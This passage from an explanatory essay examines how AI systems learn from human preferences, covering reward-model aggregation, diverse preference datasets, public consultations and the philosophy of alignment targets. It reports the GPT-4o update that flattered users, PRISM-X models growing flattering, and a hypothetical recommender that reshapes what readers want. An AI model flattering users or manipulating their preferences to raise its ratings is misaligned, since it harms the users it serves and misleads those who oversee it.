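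The last step can make the system almost always give an answer that only a modest majority prefers. Developers usually penalise the system for drifting too far from how it behaved before this training, and they choose the strength of the penalty. Suppose the system starts out giving A and B equally often, and 60 per cent of people prefer A. With one setting of the penalty, the trained system gives A 60 per cent of the time. With a penalty a tenth as strong, it gives A about 98 per cent of the time in the ideal case. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that training can magnify small errors in the scores in the same way. In this example the scores contain no error, yet the system gives the answer that 40 per cent of people prefer only about 2 per cent of the time.

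### Principles and automatic checks

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of the target. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) listed several criteria the company used to reward answers, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written principles, and whether users liked them. Developers also train models on tasks a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. They seldom publish how much each source counts.

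Tests can check a program regardless of what anyone prefers, so human comparisons matter most where no such check exists, as when somebody asks how to console a friend or what to think about abortion. For these questions, developers can write principles and have another AI model judge answers against them. But people disagree about principles too. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody has to combine different views to write the principles, and then use discretion when they conflict. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that using AI judges shifts decisions away from the people who supply comparisons, towards the judging model and whoever wrote its instructions.

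### The vote inside the reward model

When people disagree, fitting one set of scores to all their choices also combines their preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But if the developers compare all three pairs equally often and fit the Bradley–Terry model, B gets the highest score, about 1.55, while A gets 1.24 and C gets 0. The table compares people's actual choices with the choices these scores predict.

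| Pair | People who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No single scale can reproduce all three real percentages, so the fit is a compromise. It wrongly predicts that B wins most of its comparisons with A, but it gets each answer's average right. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70 per cent, and its predicted average is also 70. A's real and predicted averages are both 60 per cent. The best fit always matches the averages, because if an answer's predicted average were lower than its real one, raising its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average against the same set of answers, so the answer with the most wins overall must rank first.

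Ranking answers by their total wins is the Borda count, the points system that failed one of Arrow's conditions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard reward-model training follows the Borda count whenever the data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who is answering. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real systems follow the rule only roughly. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation back through Bradley and Terry to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

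Nobody ranks B last, whereas 40 per cent of people rank A last, so a company with varied customers may prefer B as the answer fewer of them dislike. Critics of the Borda count object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A developer could reasonably take either side, but one who treats fitting the scores as purely statistical won't notice the choice.

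The result also depends on which answers people get to compare. Suppose C is the same answer as B in clumsier words. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. Adding C puts B in first place because B beats C easily, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers that have many near-copies. Somebody then has to decide how alike two answers must be to count as copies.

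Cleaning the data can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers treat disagreement as noise and replace a divided set of judgments with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. In the example, A then wins both of its contests and comes first. So the same people's preferences can make either A or B the target, depending on what looks like routine data processing.

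### How much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its makers ask users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American grant program for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the service for the majority, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

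Each comparison counts the same, whether a student finds the information mildly dull or badly needs it. If the things that make people differ affect every answer in the same way, the scores still rank answers by how much people value them on average. The answer about the Pell Grant doesn't meet that condition, because its usefulness depends on income far more than that of most other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They don't treat the average as a perfect standard, since a few people with extreme preferences could outweigh everyone else.

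One comparison from each person also isn't enough to tell whether a group is indifferent between two answers or bitterly and evenly divided. Thurstone's method had the same weakness. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough to tell these groups apart if people's preferences have a fairly simple structure. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

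As with any points system, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with three answers, the 60 per cent who want A could claim to like C better than B. B would then win only 40 per cent of its comparisons, and A would come first. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might, if their clicks helped train a chatbot that millions of people consult about an election.

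### Changing the rule

A real reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it can't have a separately set score for every answer. It has to work from features of the text, and changing the weight of one feature changes many scores at once. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a model adds up weighted features, standard training can lead it to score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other.

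Suppose two answers are nearly identical, but one is slightly clearer and slightly longer. Everyone prefers the clearer one, but the weights that best fit all the other comparisons may penalise length more heavily than any one person would, giving the clearer answer the lower score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the proof uses two nearly identical answers, so ranking them in the wrong order might matter little in practice. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens or how bad it gets.

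Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority's ranking whenever the majority is consistent and the model can represent its ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that breaks these two requirements less often than standard training in tests on artificial and real preferences. In the example, the majority ranks the answers A, B, C, so such a rule would choose A. The 40 per cent who rank A last would have reason to prefer the Borda count.

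Instead of scoring answers on a single scale, Nash learning from human feedback looks for a way of answering that no alternative beats when people compare the two directly. If one answer beats all the others, the system gives that answer. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, as they did with the hospital, the park and the factory, it mixes the answers, and in that case would give each a third of the time. A town with one plot of land can't do this, but a chatbot can because it answers the same question thousands of times a day. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when each person makes one comparison, no rule does better than Nash learning at limiting the worst-case loss in average satisfaction. But when the system mixes answers, each user gets one by chance, regardless of what that user wants.

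*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes that groups should influence a system's behaviour in proportion to their size. If we applied this strictly to the example, the system would give A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead recorded the disagreement. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where people's judgments conflict. They tested it on a public dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful. They then tried it on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25 per cent of cases. A model that scored each answer by the very bottom of its range did so in 13 per cent, and was almost as good as the ordinary model at recognising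 helpful answers.

Judging an answer by its lowest plausible score makes sense for instructions on building a weapon. If a system judged every answer this way, it would give great power to whoever disliked an answer most. For example, it might stop discussing contraception if a small group of users found any mention of it offensive.

### Whose choices developers collect

All these rules can only combine the preferences of the people developers ask, who are often few and sometimes work for the developer. *Reflections and New Directions* reports that in one group of annotators, the people who compare or rate answers, 89.1 per cent were male and the median age was 26. The published data may also hide how much annotators disagreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that the creators of the HelpSteer2 dataset at first released only the average of five people's scores and added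 the individual scores later.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to ask a wider range of people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. The researchers found the participants on a website for paid studies. All of them spoke English, and they were more often white, Western and educated than the world's population.

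Before the conversations, participants said what they wanted from a chatbot. They largely agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, qualities that scored between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values, which averaged 54 with a wide spread. Their survey answers were also only weakly related to how they rated real responses. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task may partly explain this weak relationship. Even so, training on the ratings would probably produce a different chatbot from training on the survey, and a developer could claim that either one followed the participants' preferences.

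The answers on offer limit what people can express, just as the council's list of three projects did. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that speaks of their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model offers only several versions of the secular answer, believers can choose among them, but the data will never show that they wanted an answer that spoke of their faith.

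To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 in all. For each request, participants chose among answers selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and self-expression or security. On average people preferred a balance, but preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models nearly always leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. The 41 per cent figure is less certain than the general pattern, because an AI judge classified the models' answers, and it was right only 80 to 91 per cent of the time when tested on answers the researchers had labelled themselves.

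The researchers' remedy was to ask a single model to write a set of four answers representing diverse values. These sets included traditional answers 60 per cent of the time, up from an average of 15 per cent when they sampled each answer separately. Using this method, they collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. By their count, an earlier, widely used collection came from 115 people, all working in English.

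Values surveys can also supply training data directly. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn answers from a values survey covering 92 countries into about 500,000 artificial comparisons for 20 of those countries. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on these comparisons represented their national values better. But a survey can record that a woman in Brazil thinks religion is important without recording how she would like a chatbot to answer her question about divorce. The language models had to guess preferences like this, and a test with 176 people in three countries is only a limited check on those guesses.

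Some researchers train separate reward models for separate groups to avoid combining everyone's preferences into one standard. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this with PRISM participants from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Canada. The method separates Chileans' preferences from Canadians', but it still combines those of religious and secular Chileans. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within every country they studied.

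A developer could go further and train a system for each person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* by inviting back 530 of the original PRISM participants after two years. Each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which: one trained on that person's own earlier ratings, one trained on everybody's ratings together, one given only a description of the person, and an ordinary model. People liked the first two better than the others, but the personal version did only slightly better than the pooled one.

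This could mean that most people want similar things from a chatbot, that each person had supplied too little data (the typical participant had made only about 19 comparisons), or that their tastes had changed in two years. And if the original answers were as alike as Zhang and colleagues found, the ratings could not have captured many of the ways people differ.

Kirk and colleagues also had a language model play the part of each participant and repeat the experiment. The imitations ranked the four chatbots in roughly the right order overall, but they predicted individual people's choices poorly and were much more alike than real people. Developers who replace people with such imitations to save money would lose much of the disagreement that these datasets are meant to record.

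### A flattering update

Training on comparisons from the right people can still go wrong if those people approve of things that are bad for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

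OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It published no figures for how much weight the ratings carried, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed to the flattery.

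Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's own written principles for the model included an instruction not to flatter people.

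PRISM-X provides some independent evidence that the problem isn't limited to one company. Training on people's ratings made the models more flattering, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The experiment took less than an hour on average, so it shows that people reward these traits in the short run, but not how months of flattery would affect users. OpenAI didn't measure harm to its users either, but judged from what it saw that the update was bad for them.

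Someone who is about to leave a steady job may click thumbs-up when a chatbot calls the plan brave, and wish a year later that it had asked about their savings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the model's flattery, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The target would still be what users want, measured later. This would help the person who comes to regret leaving the job, but it might do nothing for someone who has grown so used to flattery that they are still satisfied with it a year later. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI also promised to block releases when its testers had serious doubts, even if users liked the new version, which puts the company's judgment above its users' approval.

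## Whether learned preferences should be the target: arguments and public consultations since 2020

When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it overruled users who had liked it. To do that, a company needs a standard for an AI system's behaviour besides its users' approval. Since 2020, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about what that standard should be, and several teams have asked the public.

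### Six possible targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. Suppose a man with a gambling habit tells his AI assistant to put £200 on the favourite in Saturday's race, using an account he shares with his wife. The horse then goes lame, and another becomes the favourite. The table shows what the assistant might do if it followed each of the six.

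| Target | What the assistant might do | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Bet on the lame horse, which was the favourite when he spoke | People rarely spell out everything they mean |
| Intentions | Bet on the new favourite | He may intend something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Bet every Saturday without waiting for an instruction, because he always has | His habit may be an addiction |
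| Informed preferences | Refuse, if he would want to stop after seeing his total losses | He might see them and still want to bet |
| Interests | Keep the money for his rent | What is good for him may be unfair to someone else |
| Values | Leave the money alone, because half of it is his wife's | People disagree about values |

Some of Gabriel's objections to using preferences as the target are familiar from earlier debates. People want things that harm them, want to control how others live, and lower their hopes when they have had little. He adds that preferences are hard to infer from behavior. A gambler who bets every week may enjoy the thrill, expect to win, or be unable to stop, and a system that only watches him bet can't tell which. Watching people also reveals little about what they would want in an emergency, because emergencies are rare.

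Having a system imitate good people would not avoid these difficulties, because somebody would have to choose the good people and decide whether to leave out the conduct of those who are plainly unethical. Gabriel, following Hume, argues more generally that people's choices and moral beliefs can be mistaken, so a record of them can't by itself show what an AI system ought to do.

He also does not think developers can finish the engineering first and pick the values afterwards. Training a system to get the highest total score fits well with utilitarianism, the view that the right action produces the most happiness overall. But a right can forbid an action even when it would produce more happiness. If a patient has a right to refuse surgery, a surgeon may not take the patient's kidneys, even to save two other people. A system that weighs everything in a single score may not reliably respect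 such limits.

### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel favours values as the target, and looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite their different values. He doesn't want developers to look for the one true morality and build it into machines. Even if they found it, many reasonable people would remain unconvinced, and a powerful AI system that acted on it would impose one group's morality on everyone else. He suggests three ways to find fair principles instead.

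Developers could start from principles that already have wide support, such as human rights. A Muslim, a Confucian and an atheist can all oppose torture for different reasons. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, so they give an AI system little guidance about what to aim for. Rights to food or health care would give more guidance but have less support. Agreement on principles can also be superficial. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, in which Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed widely on what those principles meant. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

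Another method is to ask what people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe. More tentatively, he thinks they would want people to keep some control over it and its benefits to reach the worst-off. But nobody can actually choose under these conditions, so theorists have to work out what people would choose, and they disagree. Rawls used the veil to argue for giving priority to the worst-off, while Harsanyi used a similar device to argue for adding up everyone's welfare with equal weights.

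People could also discuss principles and vote on them. Gabriel thinks this can make the result legitimate, because the people who live under the principles will have endorsed them. He accepts that the paradoxes of voting may arise here too.

All three methods assume that people are free and equal, and that nobody should impose their values on others. This is a value premise that most readers will accept, but someone who believes scripture should settle moral questions may not. Gabriel states the premise openly, as Myrdal recommended, so readers who reject it can at least see what they are rejecting.

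### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that satisfying preferences shouldn't be the basic standard. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and sometimes have no settled preference. A woman deciding whether to take a job abroad or stay near her ageing father may be unable to rank the two, even though she doesn't think them equally good. If a researcher makes her choose, a reward model will turn her answer into a score as if she had weighed both options on one scale.

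They also point out that RLHF often asks contractors which of two answers is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they want. A contractor may enjoy a rude answer more and still mark it as more harmful, because she is applying the developer's standard. Her choice is evidence about which answer meets that standard, as she understands it. A developer who trains a system on such choices can't make even the descriptive claim that the system now behaves as people want.

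Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make these standards explicit and fit them to each system's role. For a self-driving car, they would include the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which they take to mean admitting uncertainty about what someone wants, helping with a hard choice without claiming to know the best option, leaving people free to change their values without manipulating them, and declining to harm others. Such an assistant would help the woman find out what each choice involves and leave the decision to her.

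Preferences would still matter, but the relevant norm would determine whose preferences count and for what. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, that is good evidence that they would enjoy it. But they may not be the right people to decide whether the chatbot ought to do it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto. For judgments about harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people most likely to suffer it, who also tend to know most about it.

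One proposal is to have the people a system affects negotiate its norms. This should be easier than agreeing on a ranking of all outcomes, since a Catholic and an atheist can agree on how a tutoring system should treat pupils without agreeing about God. Where people can't agree, each side can often run its own system, as long as neither system does much harm to outsiders. But some disputes are about who counts as an outsider. If one side believes that a system offering advice on abortion endangers unborn children, and the other denies that the unborn have any claim to protection, separate systems won't satisfy both.

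Appealing to a role also doesn't show that the role is a good one. An AI debt collector could meet every norm of its trade and still frighten families into paying before they buy food. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that developers must justify a system's norms to everyone with a stake in it, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The families could then object, but somebody would have to judge whether their objection was reasonable, and they couldn't do that by counting preferences.

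### What Hume's gap rules out

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a more sweeping case against learning values from data. It first argues that choices are ambiguous. Someone who picks answer A over answer B may be expressing a deep moral conviction, following a whim or the crowd, misunderstanding B, or trying to influence the system's later answers, and the record looks the same in every case. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of such data can resolve the ambiguity, because what people chose is logically distinct from what they ought to have chosen.

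This argument conflates two questions. The first is why someone made a choice. That is a question of fact, and researchers can make progress on it by repeating the comparison a month later to detect whims, testing whether the person understood both answers, or asking again in private. The second is whether an AI system ought to follow even a sincere, stable and well-informed preference. More data won't answer that without a premise linking what people prefer to what the system ought to do.

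A defender of preference learning can assume, for example, that an assistant ought to help people get what they want within certain limits, and then use data to estimate what they want. Spizzirri objects that this kind of reply only moves the gap between facts and values, because the assumption is itself a normative commitment. That is true, but it is a problem only for someone who claims to have made no such commitment. A doctor who prescribes a drug because trials show that it prevents strokes also assumes that strokes are bad for people, and that doesn't make the trials pointless.

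Spizzirri's alternative, a system that keeps revising its values through contact with people, also needs a bridge premise, namely that people's continuing moral discussion is worth following. Spizzirri concedes that such a system wouldn't solve Hume's problem. So the argument refutes the claim that preference learning needs no bridge premise, but it doesn't rule out preference learning by people who state and defend one.

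Spizzirri also disputes the common premise that a single score can represent people's values. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to discover. If he was right, a reward model that puts every answer on one scale misrepresents what people value. Developers can keep a separate score for each value, but when the scores conflict, the system must still give one answer. For example, it could give a climber who asks about a dangerous route either a full description or a warning to stay away, and a principle of being helpful and harmless doesn't settle which.

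Berlin's view limits what a score can mean, but a system can still learn a good deal from people's preferences. Exact weights are often unnecessary, as Sen argued about comparisons between people. Almost everyone would rank a clear and safe answer above a confusing and dangerous one. Where no ranking is available, an assistant can, for example, describe a climbing route and its dangers and let the climber decide. Spizzirri accepts that people live with conflicts between values without resolving them, and it would be odd to require a machine to resolve them.

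### Evidence and fairness

Two bridge premises could justify learning from preferences. The first treats preferences as fallible evidence of what is good, as Mill's defenders treated desires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly say that preferences can serve as proxies for people's values but shouldn't themselves be the target. A developer who accepts this premise should ask how good each piece of evidence is and be ready to overrule it. For example, a nurse's judgment of two answers about dressing a wound is better evidence than an accountant's.

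The other premise appeals to fairness. When people disagree about how an AI system should behave, and none of them can prove the others wrong, giving each an equal say treats them as equals. An equal say is fair even if the result is wrong. A citizen can believe that her neighbours elected the wrong mayor and still accept that he is entitled to hold office. Similarly, she could think a chatbot is too cautious and still accept that its developers had a right to make it so, because everyone, including her, had a fair chance to object.

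Fairness therefore supports a claim about the developers' authority, not about whether their system behaves well. The argument applies only if the people affected had a say, and comparisons by a few hundred contractors don't give them one. It also has limits, since even a fair vote doesn't entitle a majority to close a park to a religious minority.

Who should be surveyed can depend on which of the two premises the survey is based on. Nurses are the right people to ask for evidence about wound care, but a fair decision on whether chatbots may discuss abortion with teenagers should involve everyone, including people who know little about it. Researchers who have consulted the public about AI have mostly wanted both fairness and wisdom, and this has affected how they combine the answers.

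### Voting on rules for a chatbot

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe an early attempt, with the AI company Anthropic, to train a language model on principles from the public. They asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers then selected proposals based on the votes, grouped them and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on these.

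The voting platform Polis favours proposals with support across different groups of voters, which may not be the proposals with the most votes. Suppose 70 participants tend to vote one way and 30 another. Proposal X wins 90 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller, or 69 votes. Proposal Y wins 60 per cent of each group, or 60 votes. A simple count puts X first. If the organisers instead multiply the two groups' shares, X scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and Y scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so Y comes first.

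*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. Favouring broad support reduces this problem, since a large group can't easily pass a proposal that a smaller one opposes. But it doesn't protect people who are too few to show up as a group in the voting.

The same article reports that the model trained on the public's principles performed as well as Anthropic's own version or better. This is evidence that consulting the public needn't make a model worse, but it doesn't show that the model did what the public asked. *C3AI* notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely models trained this way follow any specific principle. Because the researchers had rewritten the public's proposals, even a model that followed every principle perfectly would have been following the researchers'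 wording.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, make the more basic criticism that the exercise collected comments rather than values. The comments that won support included calls for an AI system to "always do the right thing", to be fun, and to not give advice. Two people can vote for doing the right thing but disagree about what is right in particular cases. A ban on giving advice is a policy rather than a value, and someone might support it because they respect people's independence or because they fear the advice would be bad. Looking for broad support can make the problem worse, because people have little reason to vote against a vague comment.

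### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues define values by what people pay attention to when they make choices. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Being open is only a practical requirement, but she cherishes intimacy, so only looking for intimacy counts as a value. This definition also separates values that share a name. Two people may both value honesty, but one pays attention to the limits of her evidence and the other to whether her words fit her deepest feelings.

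They tested a method of collecting such values on 500 Americans who matched the country's population by age, sex and political affiliation. It had four steps:

1. A chatbot asked each person what an AI system should consider when answering a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. If they replied with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", it asked about meaningful choices they had made themselves.
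2. The chatbot wrote up their answer as a short description of a value, which they could correct.
3. A language model wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser.
4. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They called the resulting network a moral graph.

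To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages by the links between them. If participants think that value A is wiser than B, and that D is wiser than A, D's score reflects both judgments. In an ordinary vote, D would get only the votes that people cast for it directly.

The final graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows, and half the participants finished within about 15 minutes. Of all participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. One value, about making an informed and independent choice, came from the answers of women who had considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that their method can recognise experience without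 anyone choosing experts beforehand. The example is encouraging, but one value on one question isn't enough to establish that the method usually does so.

The high approval figures are hard to interpret. The language model wrote its stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a well-told story. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases can affect the results. A study could test whether the storytelling swayed participants by showing others stories in which the same people move in the opposite direction, and seeing whether they call that wiser too.

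The interview may also remove some of the disagreement it is supposed to resolve. Klingefjord and colleagues found that opponents of abortion could arrive at values such as helping someone find people with more life experience to consult, which a supporter of abortion rights can easily endorse. But someone who says abortion is murder is making a claim about what the girl may do, and that claim is lost when the chatbot asks how he makes his own choices. He may recognise the value as his and still think the AI system should oppose the abortion.

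Even so, the method improves on asking people what they want, because it would record what a smoker thinks of her habit rather than her craving for a cigarette. Its bridge premise, that an AI system should act on the values most people judge wiser, is also easier to accept than the premise that it should give people whatever they want. But the survey still measures only which values participants judge wiser, and most of them can be wrong about that too.

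### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The company announced a major revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) and said it wanted much broader public input. It had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported that over 1,000 people surveyed worldwide largely agreed with the Model Spec, and that the company had changed parts of the document where they didn't.

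LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the agreement was 80 per cent, that participants were originally from more than 50 countries, and that OpenAI revised its guidelines on political content. An even split across 50 countries would mean about 20 people from each, which is enough to reveal objections OpenAI hadn't thought of but too few to establish what Nigerians or Indonesians want.

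An 80 per cent agreement rate also depends on the cases in the survey. Nearly everybody agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help a stranger build a bomb, so a survey with many questions like that would produce a higher figure than one focused on abortion and religion, even with the same people and the same document.

According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and declined the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also released the survey data so other researchers can check its interpretation.

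A company can refuse a proposal as infeasible and still treat the public's wishes as the target, but if it refuses one on principle, it puts another standard above those wishes. This may be the right decision, but the company then has to justify the principle on grounds other than the survey results. OpenAI says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, yet it decided which proposals to accept. It used the public's answers as advice, as British statisticians did when they held a national debate on well-being.

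OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document with a process for changing its parts, and says the company is investing in this kind of public feedback. Repeating the survey would help if opinions change, but OpenAI would still have to decide which changes to follow.

### Targets that go out of date

Spizzirri argues that any fixed target will eventually stop working for a sufficiently capable and independent AI system, because the system changes the world people wrote the target for. Suppose developers train an assistant to get its user's consent before it does anything important. After a year of friendly conversation, the user trusts the assistant so much that she approves things she would once have refused. The assistant still follows the rule, but her consent protects her less than it did at first. On Spizzirri's view, retraining the assistant on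 new preferences only replaces one fixed target with another.

The example is a good reason to revise rules, but it doesn't show that every fixed rule fails or that constant revision is safer. Some rules are useful because opinion can't easily change them. A law against excluding religious minorities from parks is most useful when the majority wants to exclude them, and a system that kept adapting to the moral views around it might help exclude them. Spizzirri acknowledges that values formed in this way could drift or be manipulated, and that monitoring them might itself require a fixed standard.

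Spizzirri cites experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which AI models given tools and more independence behaved worse than expected from ordinary tests. Those experiments didn't compare models with fixed values to models with continually revised ones, so they can't show that fixing the values caused the worse behavior. Spizzirri calls the prediction an "empirical wager" and accepts fixed targets for limited, closely supervised tools. Spizzirri also admits the force of the objection that the proposed alternative is so far only a placeholder for a solution.

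Gabriel's conclusion is more modest. Earlier societies accepted serious injustices, and people today may be making similar errors, so he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. One response is to aim at what people would come to want. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals, and had spent more time growing up together. The system would act where these imagined wishes agreed.

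This is an idealised preference for the whole human species, and it inherits the difficulties of working out what one well-informed person would want. Imagining that people had grown up together adds another difficulty, because upbringing shapes values and the result may depend on whose schools, religion and jokes the imagined community shares. If people's wishes still conflicted, the system would have to leave the conflict unresolved or apply a rule for combining them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that it is far from clear how to put such abstract ideas into practice. If the system predicted that people would eventually approve of something they now find appalling, they would have no independent way to check the prediction.

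In 2024, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released ProgressGym, a more empirical project that aims to keep AI systems from locking in the values of the present. They trained language models on historical texts from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first, to represent each century's outlook. Other researchers can use these models to test whether an AI system keeps up with changing values, whether it can predict the next change, and how it behaves when people and AI influence each other's values.

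Suppose a method learns from texts up to 1800 and correctly predicts that later writers will turn against slavery. It has predicted a change in opinion, but to say that it has predicted moral progress, the researchers must also hold that the change was for the better. Hardly anyone will dispute this about slavery, but a method trained on texts up to 1900 might also have predicted the growing enthusiasm for eugenics that Hertzler shared. Both predictions could be accurate, but an AI system should have acted on only the one about slavery. The texts also mostly preserve the views of people who could read and write, and enslaved people rarely had the chance to learn.

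### Systems that change what people want

An AI system can also change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Suppose a news app can send a reader either long reports or angry video clips for a year. She prefers the reports at first, but a year of clips would give her a taste for them. The table shows how well each option satisfies her preferences at the start and end of the year, on a scale from 0 to 10.

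| What the app sends | Score by her preferences at the start | Score by her preferences at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Long reports | 7 | 7 |
| Angry clips | 3 | 9 |

If the developers train the app to get the highest score at the end of the year, it will send clips. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because readers who have acquired a taste for clips give higher ratings. The app raises its score by changing what readers want, much as the teachers in the earlier example eliminated the shortage of school places by persuading girls not to want them.

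Scoring the app by her initial preferences would favour the reports, but the same rule would stop the app from introducing her to poetry that she doesn't care for now but would come to love. The developers could average the two scores, but the result depends on the weights, which neither set of preferences can determine. If her final preferences get a weight of w and her initial ones get 1 − w, the clips score 3(1 − w) + 9w, or 3 + 6w, and beat the reports when w is more than two-thirds.

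Better information doesn't always help either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish people who learn something from people whose values change. The reader who has come to like clips may not be mistaken about any fact, so correcting her beliefs might not change her taste. Developers would need a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it isn't obvious how to do this.

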